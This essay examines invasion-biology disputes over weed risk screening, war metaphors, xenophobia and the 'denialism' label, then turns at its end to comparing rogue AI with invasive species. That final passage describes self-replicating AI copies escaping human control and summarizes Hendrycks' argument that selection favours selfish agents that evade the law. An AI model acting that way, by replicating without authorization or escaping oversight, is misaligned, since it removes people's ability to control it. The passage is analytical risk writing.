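Australia has screened proposed plant imports in this way since the 1990s. Its Weed Risk Assessment uses 49 questions about a plant's biology, the climates it tolerates and its record in other countries. Officials reject plants that could grow in Australia and closely resemble known weeds, accept those that seem harmless, and ask for more information about the rest. Smith writes that the system treats each new plant as a potential weed and leaves the applicant to show how it differs from one. But an applicant can do this with ordinary facts about the plant, so the system doesn't require the impossible proof of safety that Guiaşu and Tindale objected to.

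Researchers have tested the system in several parts of the world on plants whose behaviour they already knew. According to *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon, 2008), it correctly rejected 90 percent of major invaders on average, and accepted 70 percent of plants that had not become invasive. If officials also excluded the harmless plants that needed further evaluation, they would block up to 294 of the 980 harmless species in the invented example, and H would have to be about 16 times B. But a second round of questions settled most of the uncertain cases, so the real number should be lower.

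Lonsdale distrusts such tests, partly because their results seem too good. Whether a plant invades depends on its surroundings and on luck as well as on its traits, so traits alone shouldn't predict the outcome so well. He thinks how researchers ran the tests could explain some of the apparent accuracy. They often evaluated a system on the same group of plants they had used to design it, and the people who answered the questions might already have known which plants were weeds. The researchers also described plants as they grow abroad, where many are more vigorous because they have escaped their pests. But an official assessing a new import has to rely on how the plant grows at home.

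Smith found that accuracy also varied between plant families. In the Australian test, the system accepted none of the harmless species in the grass and daisy families, although the sample included few of them. She also found that it was poor at detecting weeds of natural areas, a serious weakness for conservationists, who worry more about those weeds than about weeds in wheat fields.

### Whether screening pays

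Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2006), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, asked whether a test with so many false alarms could still be worth using. They studied Australia's trade in ornamental plants, for which economists had already estimated both damage and sales. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, invasive ornamental plants cost Australia more than $2 billion a year, while the screening programme cost about $213,000 a year. Keller and his co-authors found that screening would pay for itself in just over ten years and save up to $1.8 billion over 50 years.

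Lodge told the trade newsletter Land Letter that they had used very low estimates of damage and probably high estimates of the plants' benefits (O'Donnell 2006, *More aggressive import screening is cost-effective, says study*). The damage estimates covered mostly herbicide spending and left out environmental costs, so counting lost native species would make screening look even better.

Their base rate was less obviously cautious. They assumed that just over 5 percent of introduced plants become invasive, because 1,366 of the 25,360 foreign plant species introduced to Australia had done so. O'Donnell calls this conservative, but Smith thought the true rate for deliberate introductions was most likely between 2 and 5.6 percent, so 5 percent is near the top of her range. She also cited an estimate that only 0.23 percent of the species imported to Australia had become weeds. The estimates differ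 partly because researchers disagree about how bad a plant has to be to count as a weed.

The choice of base rate matters a great deal. For a test that is right 90 percent of the time, the smallest ratio of harm to benefit at which blocking pays changes as follows:

| Harmful species per 1,000 proposed | Harmful species flagged | Harmless species flagged | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.1 | 99.8 | 48 × B |
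| 20 | 18 | 98 | 5.4 × B |
| 54 | 48.6 | 94.6 | 1.9 × B |
| 130 | 117 | 87 | 0.7 × B |

The last row comes from 463 grasses and legumes brought to northern Australia to feed livestock. Lonsdale found that 13 percent of them became weeds and 96 percent of the introductions were useful to no one. Blocking a harmless species from a group like this would lose very little, because the average benefit is close to zero. However, counting minor weeds as harmful raises the base rate but lowers the average harm per weed.

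A much less accurate test can also pay if weeds are costly enough. The slides for *Cost-sensitive risk assessment for invasive plants in the United States* (2017) describe a statistical model that caught only 59 percent of weeds and wrongly rejected 23 percent of other plants. The expected gain was still $100,000 to $140,000 for each species assessed. In the higher estimate, an average weed costs $9.32 million and trade in an average plant is worth $410,000, so H is about 23 times B. At a base rate of 2 percent, such a model would flag about 12 weeds and 225 harmless plants per 1,000, so screening would pay only if H were at least 19 times B. With H at 23 times B, it would pay by a small margin. Screening animals may also pay. *Risk assessments to block invasive wildlife pay off, study shows*, from UC Davis, describes a study that estimated a net benefit of $54,000 to $141,000 for each reptile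 or amphibian species.

Philip Hulme, one of the invasion biologists who criticized Thomas and Palmer's British survey, argued in *Weed risk assessment* (2012) that the tests are usually too inaccurate for such low base rates, even after allowing for costs and benefits. He suspected that improved versions would still do no better than simply asking whether the plant has invaded elsewhere and how well the climate suits it. He preferred to put more money into finding and managing weeds after they arrive, since plants are easy to survey and often take a long time to spread.

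Slides on the USDA website criticize this plan for assuming that early detection and management work, and compare it to the joke about an economist on a desert island who opens his tinned food by assuming a can opener. The objection is fair, because even when a plant takes decades to spread, managers will find it in time only if somebody is looking. Hulme later defended the tests with Keller, Lodge, Simberloff and others in *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management*. The title calls the tests a "component" of risk management, which is compatible with his earlier advice, since a country can both screen imports and search for the weeds that get through.

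### Three separate decisions

Much of the dispute over the burden of proof comes from treating three decisions as one: whether to admit a species, whether to keep fighting one that is already widespread, and whether to eradicate a population that has just appeared. The available evidence and the consequences of a mistake differ for each decision.

The two sides disagree least about screening species before they enter a country, since Davis and his co-authors also support border controls. A test like Australia's fits their advice to look beyond origin, because every plant it assesses is foreign and officials admit many of them. A government that wrongly admits a garden plant may never be able to reverse the decision, whereas it can reconsider a refusal if new evidence appears, and gardeners can usually buy another plant instead. This argument for caution applies only to species that somebody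 asks to import. That includes many plants, since people brought in about two-thirds of Australia's established foreign plants for gardens or farming. But the brown tree snake reached Guam by accident, and insects and plant diseases mostly arrive that way too, so inspectors also have to consider what a shipment might carry unnoticed.

When a species is already widespread, the critics have the better argument for asking for evidence first. Some of its effects are already visible, and another year of study will usually make little difference to its range. Control may also have to continue indefinitely. The United States and Canada have spent about $15 million a year since 1956 on controlling sea lampreys in the Great Lakes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2006 account. Anyone who wants to spend that much should be able to show that the species does harm and that control reduces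 the harm. For devil's claw in Australia, nobody had shown either. Simberloff and his colleagues give similar advice on long-established populations.

The edge of a species' range is an exception, because managers there may still be able to keep the species out of new places. In 2003, American agencies spent more than $14 million to slow the spread of the European gypsy moth along a line through ten states. Keller (2006) found in *Ecological and Bioeconomic Risk Assessment for Invasive Species* that it can also be worth the cost to predict which places an established invader could reach and to protect them.

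The hardest decision is about a small population that has just appeared. In New Zealand, removing plants early cost on average a fortieth as much as trying to remove widespread ones. If managers would otherwise pay the full cost later for every species that became harmful, early removal would be cheaper whenever the chance of serious harm was above one in 40. Early removal could be justified at an even lower chance if late attempts usually fail, or if the species might cause an extinction. But early attempts can fail too, as some of the plant eradications in the Galápagos did, and managers who spend money now to avoid a cost in 30 years could have used it for something else.

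A threshold of 2.5 percent is far below proof, and many new populations would probably exceed it. Davis and his co-authors advise setting priorities by a species' effects, but they don't explain how to do this for a population too new to have had any. It would help to consider the species' biology, as Lerdau and Wickham suggest, and its record in other countries. The critics could still object to killing animals on a 3 percent chance that they will become a problem, and managers can't determine from a calculation of costs how much weight to give that objection.

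## War metaphors and the charge of xenophobia

Conservationists who want people to act before a new species does harm have to make them worry about it, and many have used the language of war to do so. Critics say this language misdescribes the biology, leads to bad policy, erodes public trust in scientists, and grew out of hostility to foreigners or encourages it. Any of these criticisms could be true without the others, since a metaphor can be inaccurate and still raise money for a good cause, or offend immigrants without changing what managers do.

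### How common the war words are

The military metaphor is as old as the field, since Elton put "invasions" in the title of his 1958 book. Brendon Larson (2005), in *The war of the roses*, mentions a suggestion by Davis and colleagues that fear of a German invasion of Britain had influenced Elton's views. He also cites a later popular book that compares introductions to a bombardment in which most shells are duds, another that uses "beachhead", "battle" and "overrun", and scientists' terms such as "enemy release" and "novel weapons". *Parallels and discrepancies between non‐native species introductions and human migration* adds "invasional meltdown" and points out that such language was common throughout ecology after the two world wars.

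Journalists and politicians also use military language. According to The Biologist's *Watch your language* (2020), British MPs called in 2019 for a "citizens' army" against invasive species. Clarke (2020) analysed 924 news articles about the emerald ash borer, a beetle that has killed millions of American ash trees. Of these articles, 77 percent framed the risk in a distinctive way, and most of those used negative frames, such as military or fatalistic language.

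In *Does invasive species research use more militaristic language than other ecology*, Janovsky and Larson (2019; Eric Larson, not Brendon) compared journal articles on invasive species with articles on other ecological topics. They covered basic and applied journals, and included only articles whose lead authors worked in the United States so that they could compare the country's years of war and peace. The percentage of articles with any military language did not differ significantly between invasive species research and other ecology, but the articles on invasive species used such words more often per article.

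The critics are therefore right that invasion biologists use more militaristic language than other ecologists, but other ecologists use it too, as when they call a plant's predators and parasites its "natural enemies". Janovsky and Larson found no significant difference in its use between wartime and peacetime. This is weak evidence against Brendon Larson's suggestion that fears after the attacks of September 11, 2001, might be influencing how people saw invasive species. But a word count can't show whether the words mislead anyone. In a passage quoted in Horizons' *Invasive species*, Janovsky and Larson defend "invasive" as a useful term but call talk of a "war" on invasive species "hyperbolic or distasteful".

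### What the war metaphor gets wrong

Brendon Larson argues that war is a poor description of biological invasions. A war has two opposing sides, but people carry non-native species around the world and create the disturbed ground where many of them thrive. By changing the flow of rivers, people helped tamarisk establish itself in the American Southwest, and bulldozers made new habitat for fire ants. People brought the rambler rose to eastern North America as a garden plant, then later planted it along highways and used it to control erosion.

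War language also suggests that one side can win, but Larson expects that people will never remove many introduced species. Some have interbred with native species, so nobody can remove one without the other. Removal can also hurt native species. In California's Central Valley, the rapidly declining tricolored blackbird nests in patches of introduced Himalayan blackberry. Finally, Larson considers war language inaccurate because it treats thousands of different species as a single enemy, when managers ought to consider them case by case.

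His first point fits the grasses in the Garry oak meadows better than the brown tree snake, because the grasses owed their dominance partly to people suppressing fires. People did bring the snake to Guam, but it didn't depend on habitat destruction to wipe out the birds. Managers do sometimes succeed, and "eradication" is an accurate word for removing every rat from a small island. The war metaphor is most misleading for widespread plants, where a promise of victory could keep people paying for a campaign that can't succeed.

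Colautti and MacIsaac (2004), in *A neutral terminology to define 'invasive' species*, proposed replacing loaded words with numbered stages. A species at stage III is established but local and rare. At stage IVa it is widespread but still rare, at IVb local but dominant, and at V both widespread and dominant. A researcher could then define "invasive" as stages IVa and V, and readers would know she meant spread. They also wanted ecologists to treat invasion as something that happens to a population in a particular place, not as a trait of a species.

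Numbers like these would prevent much confusion between scientists, but the label "stage IVa" is unlikely to alarm boat owners enough to make them clean their hulls. Although Brendon Larson dislikes war metaphors, he later criticized the scheme. He argued that no scientific vocabulary can be fully objective and that Colautti and MacIsaac had ignored how subjectivity motivates scientists and helps the public discuss their work. In 2024, Soto and colleagues instead chose simplified terms made of ordinary words, beginning with "non-native", and translated them into 28 other languages.

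### Effects on policy and public trust

Larson accepts that war language may have drawn attention to invasive species, but he expects it to fail in the long run. Very intense language can turn an audience against the message, and people who hear constant warnings may stop believing them. Scientists who sound committed to a fight may also seem less objective. He cites a study from the Pacific Northwest in which people involved in natural resource decisions wanted ecologists to help managers apply ecological knowledge, not to campaign for particular decisions.

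Larson's two main examples of conflict come from California. In 1997 the state's Department of Fish and Game announced that it would kill invasive pike by poisoning a reservoir that supplied water to the town of Portola. Residents felt that the state was making war on them. On Anacapa Island, the National Park Service spent $1 million dropping poison pellets from helicopters to kill rats, and came into conflict with a local animal rights group. Larson suggests that the rhetoric may have contributed to both disputes. It may have, but most towns would object to poison in their water, and animal rights groups would oppose killing rats, whatever language officials used.

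Experiments are better evidence because researchers can change only the words. One team in Wisconsin tested five kinds of Facebook advertisement about zebra mussels. Wisconsin Sea Grant's *New research provides guidance for effective public messaging about invasive species prevention* reports that the ads reached 270,000 people in the state with an interest in lakes, boating or fishing. One version described the mussels as hitchhikers, one used military language, one used nativist language, one appealed to people to protect their lakes, and one explained the mussels' effects without a metaphor. Shaw and Campbell, two of the researchers, say they added the appeal to protect lakes after female reviewers found the military and nativist versions too male-centric.

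Neither the military nor the nativist ads did better than the plain scientific ones. The hitchhiker and protective ads cost significantly more per click, although people shared the hitchhiker ads more often. No version differed significantly from the scientific one in the number of comments. The results support neither side, since the war words neither attracted more people nor measurably put them off. Michigan Sea Grant's *Invasive Species Language Workshop Report* (2024) concludes from them that scientific messages work as well as military or nativist ones. That's a reasonable guide for writing ads, but a click shows only that someone wanted to read more, not that they supported killing non-native species or trusted the people who paid for the ad.

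Kohl, Collins and Eichholz (2020), in *Metaphor, Trust and Support for Non-native Species Control*, measured support for controlling non-native species in a representative sample of 1,042 U.S. residents. The word "invasive" slightly increased support for two of three control methods and made no clear difference for the third. Since "invasive" also means that a species spreads or does harm, the small effect may come from that information rather than from the metaphor.

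Kohl and colleagues also found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support all three methods, and that trust in scientists predicted support for two. This gives some weight to Larson's worry about credibility. If war language reduced trust in scientists even slightly, that could cancel the small gain from "invasive". Golebie and van Riper (2022) describe the record of war metaphors in messages about aquatic invaders as mixed, which seems right. There isn't good evidence that managers need these words or that the words have done much damage.

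### The charge of xenophobia

Banu Subramaniam, an ecologist and feminist critic of science, compared American news coverage of introduced species with the way people talk about immigrants in *The Aliens Have Landed!* (2001). She found the same complaints in both, namely that the newcomers arrive by stealth, breed uncontrollably, spread disease, crowd out the natives and drain the economy. One article on introduced species opened by reporting that "immigrants are forcing old-timers out of their homes".

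Subramaniam argues that Americans anxious about globalization have transferred that anxiety to foreign species. She compares this to the panics about germs that, according to the historian Nancy Tomes, coincided with periods of heavy immigration to the United States. She also finds it ironic that "native" has come to suggest the descendants of white settlers, who displaced the original natives. She doesn't deny that native species are disappearing, and she doesn't want people to move plants and animals around freely.

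Her most serious argument is that foreign plants may get too much of the blame. They often grow on ground that people have already disturbed, so a country that concentrates on keeping them out may neglect the development that let them in. Ecologists can test this without knowing anyone's motives, and the removal experiments in Canada support it for at least some plants.

Her evidence on motives is weaker. She took it mostly from the popular press. She acknowledges that scholarly articles are usually less sensational, but adds that the same biologists write differently for the public. She also did not compare this coverage with coverage of native pests or pollution, which journalists can make frightening too. Some of the language she finds suspicious is factual. One of her examples of the fear of foreign fertility is a passage saying that a flowering stem of Canada thistle can produce 40,000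 seeds, which a gardener would want to know wherever the thistle came from.

Other critics have looked for xenophobia in the history of gardening. Peretti suggested that conservationists' bias against alien species may have roots in xenophobia and racism. The landscape historians Gert Gröning and Joachim Wolschke-Bulmahn described a "mania for native plants" in Germany, including under the Nazis. Pioneer Works' *Barbarians at the Gate* draws on their work to present invasion biology in "a strange new light". In 1994 the journalist Michael Pollan took the German case as a warning against "ideology in the garden masquerading as science". He hoped he wasn't implying that American natural gardening was a crypto-fascist movement, but he doubted that science alone explained the fashion for native plants at a time of anxiety about immigration. *Invasive Species Denialism and the Future of Invasion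 Management* (Simberloff 2020) quotes Pollan alongside Hugh Raffles, who wrote in 2011 that the native species movement and the campaign against immigrants are both "motivated by the fear of being swamped by aliens".

### Simberloff's reply

Simberloff had already answered the charge at length in *Confronting introduced species* (2003). He agreed that the Nazi drive to eliminate foreign plants was related to the campaign to eliminate people the Nazis did not consider Aryan, and that some American garden writers of the early twentieth century used the nativist language of their day. He also accepted that nobody can prove a particular aesthetic judgement owes nothing to racism, but he argued that most such judgements have no clear link to it. He thinks people should believe invasion biologists when they say, as their predecessors did a century earlier, that they want to prevent ecological and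 economic damage, because that damage is easy to document.

A claim about damage can be true regardless of who else believed it or why. Rats on Lord Howe Island would have eaten the same birds even if every ecologist who studied them had been xenophobic. The German history is therefore not evidence about whether introduced species do harm, but it does give biologists a reason to be careful about how they describe that harm.

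Motives matter more where there is little evidence of harm, because the judgment that a species is harmful could then rest on prejudice. Simberloff's reply is strong for rats but weak for devil's claw, which nobody had shown to do much damage. It also doesn't fully account for the 37 percent of invasion biologists in Young and Larson's survey who called exotic species an undesirable part of the environment. But disliking foreign plants isn't the same as disliking foreign people. Critics who think the two go together could survey people about both, which would provide better evidence than more examples of similar vocabulary.

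The biology does not support hostility towards immigrants. Invasion biologists worry about introduced species mainly because those species share no evolutionary history with the ones they meet, whereas immigrants join other members of their own species. Politicians can still hijack scholarly comparisons between migrants and invasive species, warns Undark's opinion piece *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk* (2025). It points to "Protecting the American People Against Invasion", an executive order on immigration that Donald Trump issued on his first day back in office. The order's title is a good example of the rhetoric but poor evidence that ecologists inspired it, since people called unwelcome arrivals an invasion long before biologists did. *Parallels and discrepancies* sensibly asks politicians and journalists not to co-opt the field's terms, and asks scientists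 to choose those terms carefully.

### New names for old pests

Biologists now disagree about how far to change their vocabulary. In one call for more inclusive language, an author recalled being tired, as a student in the United States, of hearing that species from other countries were destroying pristine American ecosystems. This reminded the author of people who tell people of color to go back where they came from. A 2023 post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *On the harm, violence, and danger of wrongspeak in ecology and evolution*, objected that the call offered no evidence that the terminology was offensive except this one student's weariness. One recollection can't show how many students feel the same way, but it would be easy to ask them. Horizons reports proposals to replace "invasive" with terms such as "displaced" or "potentially harmful". Michigan State University's *Alien language*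 instead recommends giving communicators more metaphors to choose from, so that they don't always have to talk about waging war or fighting foreigners.

Some names have already changed. In 2021 the Entomological Society of America dropped "gypsy moth" from its list of common names because many Romani people regard "gypsy" as a slur. The next year it adopted "spongy moth," after the insect's spongy egg masses. Switching to the new name takes biologists almost no effort, and it describes the animal better than the old one.

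"Asian carp" was harder to replace, because it covered several species from Asia that have spread through American rivers. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service switched to "invasive carp" in 2021, amid concern about hostility to Asian Americans. The change removed the reference to a continent but kept the military metaphor, and it named fish native to China after a judgement about their behaviour in America. In 2022 Illinois began marketing the fish as "copi", hoping that people would eat more of it.

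## The accusation of denialism, and the line between facts and values

Some critics accuse invasion biologists of prejudice, and some invasion biologists accuse their critics of denying science. It matters whether the second accusation is true, because scientists can reasonably stop debating people who reject well-established facts, but they don't have that reason to ignore people who accept the facts and weigh them differently.

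James Russell and Tim Blackburn (2017), two conservation biologists, made the accusation of denialism in a leading ecology journal. They called informed scepticism about the impacts of invasive species important, but thought some critics had gone beyond it. In their view, denialism arises when people mix up differences in values with uncertainty about impacts.

### The accusation and the first replies

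Russell and Blackburn defined science denialism as "the rejection of undisputed scientific facts". According to IBTimes' *Those who believe invasive species aren't a problem are jumping on the post-truth bandwagon*, their examples included articles in The New York Times, New Scientist and The Economist. They also suspected vested interests behind the denialism, because invasion biologists often call for restrictions on moving and trading species. In a blog post, Russell compared the denial of invasive species' impacts with the tobacco lobby's campaign against research on smoking.

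Their definition of denialism doesn't cover all the opposition they complained about. A press release, *Denial of invasive species threat worries scientists* (2016), gives their view that much of it is "value-based rather than science-based". But someone who opposes killing rats because she cares about them hasn't rejected any fact, and that is a reason not to call her value-based opposition denialism.

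Russell and Blackburn also used "invasive alien species" only for species that do harm, which exposes them to Sagoff's charge of tautology. The factual question is how many non-native species belong in that category. A journalist who writes that most non-native species do little damage could still agree that every species Russell and Blackburn had in mind is harmful.

In *Disagreement About Invasive Species Does Not Equate to Denialism*, Crowley, Hinchliffe and colleagues (2017) agreed that scientists should challenge misreported evidence and manufactured doubt. But they thought Russell and Blackburn had blurred the difference between denial and honest disagreement, since people also differ over ethics, culture, politics and risk. Tassin, Thompson and colleagues (2017) stated their objection in their title, *Determining whether the impacts of introduced species are negative cannot be based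 solely on science*. According to Munro, Steer and Linklater (2019), in *On allegations of invasive species denialism*, Davis and Chew complained that the evidence of denialism was anecdotal.

Russell and Blackburn (2017) replied in *Invasive alien species* that they had not meant to be provocative and welcomed the chance to reflect on their own science and values. They maintained that denial was increasing but, according to Munro and colleagues, still gave no evidence for this.

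### Seventy-seven examples

Ricciardi and Ryan (2017), in *The exponential growth of invasive species denialism*, tried to supply that evidence. They searched Web of Science, Google Scholar and the Google News archives for "invasive species", "non-native species" and "alien species", and picked out 77 items, published between 1994 and 2016, that they judged to express denialism. The items were journal papers, books, news and magazine articles, and broadcasts, mostly in English. They left out blogs unless a media organization ran them, so they thought their total was too low.

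An item qualified for the list if all or part of it ignored or denied scientific facts and made claims that peer-reviewed research had already refuted. It also qualified if it presented such claims as equal to the mainstream view, so a reporter who quoted a critic and an invasion biologist side by side could end up on the list.

Ricciardi and Ryan fitted an exponential curve to the number of items per year:

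y = e^(0.18x − 2.10)

Here y is the number of items and x is the number of years since 1990. On this curve the number doubles about every four years, from less than one in 2000 to between four and five in 2010 and about 13 in 2016.

Only five of the 77 items appeared in natural science journals, which Ricciardi and Ryan took as a sign that denialists avoid expert review. But they had defined genuine debate as the use of experiments, observations or new analyses of data to challenge accepted models. A critic who published new data in an ecology journal would be debating by that definition, so few such papers could have made the list. They also found that social scientists and philosophers, who normally publish outside natural science journals, wrote most of the academic items.

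The rising count could mean that people were writing more about invasive species. Boltovskoy, Sylvester and Paolucci (2018) checked this in *Invasive species denialism*. They weren't obvious opponents of the field, since Paolucci had led a 2013 study, co-written with Ricciardi, that found greater damage from non-native predators and plant-eaters. They used the same search terms in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 27,426 works from 1990 to 2016. The academic items on Ricciardi and Ryan's list, about a third of the 77, averaged 0.2 percent of that literature, and their share fell over time.

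This is good evidence that denialism was not taking over academic writing, but Ricciardi and Ryan had reported the most notable growth in the popular press. Boltovskoy and colleagues had only a rough comparison for the press. They searched YouTube, The New York Times and Discover magazine, and the number of results rose from 2 for 1990 to 447 for 2016. That is growth of about 23 percent a year, compared with about 20 percent for Ricciardi and Ryan's curve, so there is no sign that denialism's share was rising there either. However, the search probably exaggerates how fast coverage grew, because YouTube didn't exist until 2005 and little from the early 1990s is online.

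### Could the coding tell denial from disagreement?

If the articles on the list really were misleading, even a constant share would mean more misleading articles every year. David Munro, who had not previously been involved in the debate, read the 75 items in English and applied the five criteria for denialism that Ricciardi and Ryan had reportedly used. He found no item that refuted a scientific fact, and only five with passages that might meet any of the criteria.

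Munro and colleagues had asked Ricciardi which passages he and Ryan considered denialist. He replied that he and Ryan had read and discussed each article several times but had not kept a list of the evidence. Ryan later said she had extensive notes, but Ricciardi declined to share them. Munro and colleagues published the reasons for their own classifications, which makes their work easier to check.

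Their result has weaknesses too. Only one person read the articles, and his co-authors were not neutral. In Current Conservation's *Invasive species deniers*, the team says they had doubted the accusations because they knew the work of many of the accused. They also concede that judging whether a text is denialist is highly subjective. A better test would mix the critics' articles with articles by invasion biologists, remove the names and have several people score them all. Invasion biologists may also cherry-pick evidence, and neither team measured how often they do.

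Ricciardi and Ryan did give detailed evidence against Sagoff, who had objected to being on the list and compared the label to "Holocaust denier". They replied that "denier" is a standard word for someone who rejects what most of the evidence supports. They also looked for four signs of denialism: rhetoric in place of facts, repetition of debunked claims, selective quotation and unsupported accusations against experts.

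Their best evidence is how Sagoff used his sources. He quoted Downey and Richardson's statement that no documented plant extinction was attributable solely to plant invasions, but credited it to another paper. He also left out the rest of the sentence, which reports evidence that invasions have pushed native plants part of the way towards extinction.

Sagoff had also praised zebra mussels for clearing lakes, without mentioning that they had rapidly wiped out many populations of native mussels. A critic who wants to judge species by their effects has to count that loss, and also the harm that follows from the clearer water, which lets more algae grow on the lake bed. When the algae rot, they use up oxygen, and the bacteria that cause botulism thrive. The toxin passes from the mussels to the fish that eat them and then to waterbirds, and has killed more than 100,000 birds since 1999.

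Omissions like these are poor scholarship, and they look more like denial if the writer repeats them after others have pointed them out. New Scientist also removed Pearce's apparently false claim that Clavero and García-Berthou couldn't supply details of their extinction study. So Ricciardi and Ryan had some real faults to complain about.

But they also treated unsettled claims as debunked, including Sagoff's view that non-native species generally behave no differently from native ones. They answered it partly with the fortyfold difference between native and non-native plants in America, which rests on researchers' perceptions. In 2024 a large study by Lundgren and colleagues found that native and introduced large herbivores have similar effects on plants. Sagoff's claim is still too broad, but this finding supports part of it, so the question wasn't settled in 2018.

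Ricciardi and Ryan also expected denialism to take on "subtle forms". Their example was writers such as Emma Marris, who accept that a few invasions have large impacts but play down the general risk and would rather spend money on other conservation projects. Ricciardi and Ryan cite evidence that eradications help native species, and Marris may underestimate how much. But choosing between two conservation projects is also a question of priorities. If accepting the worst cases but wanting the money spent elsewhere counts as denial, Davis and his co-authors are deniers too, even though they support border controls.

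Munro and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they write that critics dispute the field's values and not its facts. Gurevitch and Padilla doubted that invaders had caused most of the extinctions attributed to them, and Thomas and Palmer disputed the threat to Britain's plants. Both pairs used data to dispute factual claims, which is an ordinary part of science.

Boltovskoy and colleagues make a more useful distinction. They accept that ecologists agree introductions pose significant risks to biodiversity, but they say ecologists do not agree that most introduced species are harmful. A critic who doubts that most are harmful is therefore taking a side in an open debate, while one who denies the risks has to explain away the harm done by the snake on Guam and the rats on Lord Howe Island.

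### The label since 2019

Both the accusations and the complaints about them have continued. Guiaşu and Tindale's *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* (2023) praises parts of the reply by Frank and colleagues as conciliatory, but objects that Frank separately accused its authors of science denialism. Linklater, Steer and Munro returned to the subject in a letter, *An update on allegations of invasive species denialism* (2024), arguing that the accusations still lacked evidence and could damage people's reputations and job prospects.

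In the same year, Pereyra and colleagues subjected invasion biologists to a similar exercise. They read the introductions of 300 papers on the effects of non-native species and scored how each presented its subject. They counted a paper as negative if it described the subject only as a conservation problem. They concluded that bias casts doubt on the whole field. Simberloff and colleagues, including Ricciardi, objected that the scoring was subjective. That objection is fair, and it applies equally to the list of 77.

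People who work with the public have found the label "denialism" too crude. Stratton, Mandrak and Klenk, in *From anti-science to environmental nihilism*, interviewed people involved with invasive species in the Great Lakes region and ran group discussions. They divided what people called denialism into denialism, cynicism and nihilism, and concluded that each needs a different response. This makes sense, because evidence of damage won't persuade a boat owner who already believes in the damage but thinks nothing can stop it. Participants also worried about shutting out people with these views.

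In 2025 Haubrock and colleagues still used the term "invasion denialism", which they applied to the systematic rejection of empirical evidence and distinguished from academic criticism. Some critics have shown they can change their minds. Ricciardi and Ryan had named the website Conservation Sense and Nonsense as devoted to attacking invasion biology. The site's *Revising the Eradication Goals of Invasion Biology* (2026) carried a review of a new book by Simberloff. The reviewer wrote that he had been "fully prepared to detest this book—until I read it", and the site's editor thanked Simberloff for looking more closely at the consequences of eradicating non-native plants.

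### Sorting the claims

We can ask what kind of claim a person is making instead of deciding whether they are a denier. Empirical claims are about what happened or will happen, while evaluative claims are about what is good or bad, or what matters more. Many claims in this dispute combine the two.

| Claim | Kind | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rats drove this bird extinct | empirical | when the rats arrived, when the birds declined, and what else changed |
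| Losing a species found nowhere else outweighs gaining two widespread ones | evaluative | arguments about what makes species valuable |
| This species is harmful | mixed | a list of its effects, then a judgement about which are bad and how bad |

A claim can be uncertain and still be factual. Nobody knows whether invaders contributed to 13 or 54 percent of recent animal extinctions, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. The evaluative claim in the table would remain in dispute even if everyone agreed which species had been lost and gained.

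Mixed claims, such as those about the golden mussel, cause the most confusion. This freshwater species reached South America around 1990. Boltovskoy and colleagues report that it encourages blooms of toxic bacteria, which often kill large numbers of fish. But young native fish eat its larvae, and at least 50 South American fish species eat the adults. Argentina's freshwater catch rose from about 10,000 tonnes a year before 1990 to about 20,000 after 1995, and researchers have tentatively attributed part of the increase to the mussel.

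More research could show whether the mussel caused the larger catch, but not how many extra tonnes of fish would make up for a toxic bloom. Two biologists could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the mussel is harmful, without either denying science. But a biologist who called the mussel harmless because she ignored the blooms would be making a factual mistake, whatever her values.

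Munro and colleagues infer from such judgements that the field's consensus is more about shared values than about facts. That doesn't follow, because the mixed claims also contain a lot of facts. Most people consider extinction bad, so the judgement that rats did harm on Lord Howe Island depends mostly on facts.

### Rats, birds and compassionate conservation

Other disagreements are mostly about values. The compassionate conservation movement gives weight to individual animals and opposes deliberately harming or killing them, even to save a species. Conservationists have traditionally put species and ecosystems first. *Individuals Matter* traces that priority partly to the biologist Michael Soulé, who in 1985 openly based conservation on value judgements, including that biological diversity has value in itself.

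*Increasing the Awareness of Animal Welfare Science in Marine Mammal Conservation* describes a third position, conservation welfare, which aims to improve the lives of as many affected animals as possible. Its supporters may accept killing introduced predators if this spares enough prey from suffering.

Suppose 5,000 rats live on an island with a bird found nowhere else. Everyone agrees that if the rats stay, they will eat 400 chicks a year and the bird will die out in 20 years. Everyone also agrees that only poison would remove the rats, and that it would remove them for good. A traditional conservationist uses the poison to save the species. A compassionate conservationist who rejects deliberate killing refuses to use it, even though she knows the bird will be lost. A supporter of conservation welfare weighs the suffering of 5,000 poisoned rats against that of the 8,000 chicks that would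 be eaten over the 20 years, and might choose the poison.

Now suppose a better survey finds that the rats eat only 50 chicks a year, or 1,000 in all, but the bird will still die out. The supporter of conservation welfare may change her mind. The other two have no reason to, because neither relied on the number of chicks.

Real disputes usually include factual questions as well, such as whether a fence would keep the rats out or how painful the poison is. *Consequences Matter* adds that conservationists already try to limit suffering and look for alternatives to killing. Bobier and Allen (2022) go further, arguing that *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice*. If they are right, the two camps could often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They couldn't do so on the imaginary island, because no alternative to killing would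 work there.

Two conservation scientists, Driscoll and Watson, have nevertheless placed arguments against culling invasive species "squarely in the realm of science denialism" (quoted in *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation*). The charge would be fair against someone who denied that rats eat chicks, or who promised without evidence that a fence would save the bird, but not against the compassionate conservationist on the island, who accepts that the bird will die out and still won't poison the rats.

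## What the dispute implies for comparing rogue AI with invasive species

Separating facts from values also helps when comparing rogue AI with invasive species. Some writers make this comparison hoping to learn from biology how dangerous AI systems that escape human control could be. They are concerned with rogue AI populations, which are copies of an AI system that run and multiply without the authorization of any person or organization. The main participants in the debate over rogue AI don't appeal to the ecologists' dispute over non-native species, so the lessons drawn from it here are inferences, except where an AI researcher has made the same point.

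### Who compares AI with invaders

The comparison dates back to at least 2018, when the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* warned that low-level algorithms could go rogue and choke off the internet.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases a broader warning on evolutionary theory. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them to different tasks, base new versions on old ones and copy the most successful. He adds that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never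 to break it, so it will often do better. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and that humans could lose control of their future.

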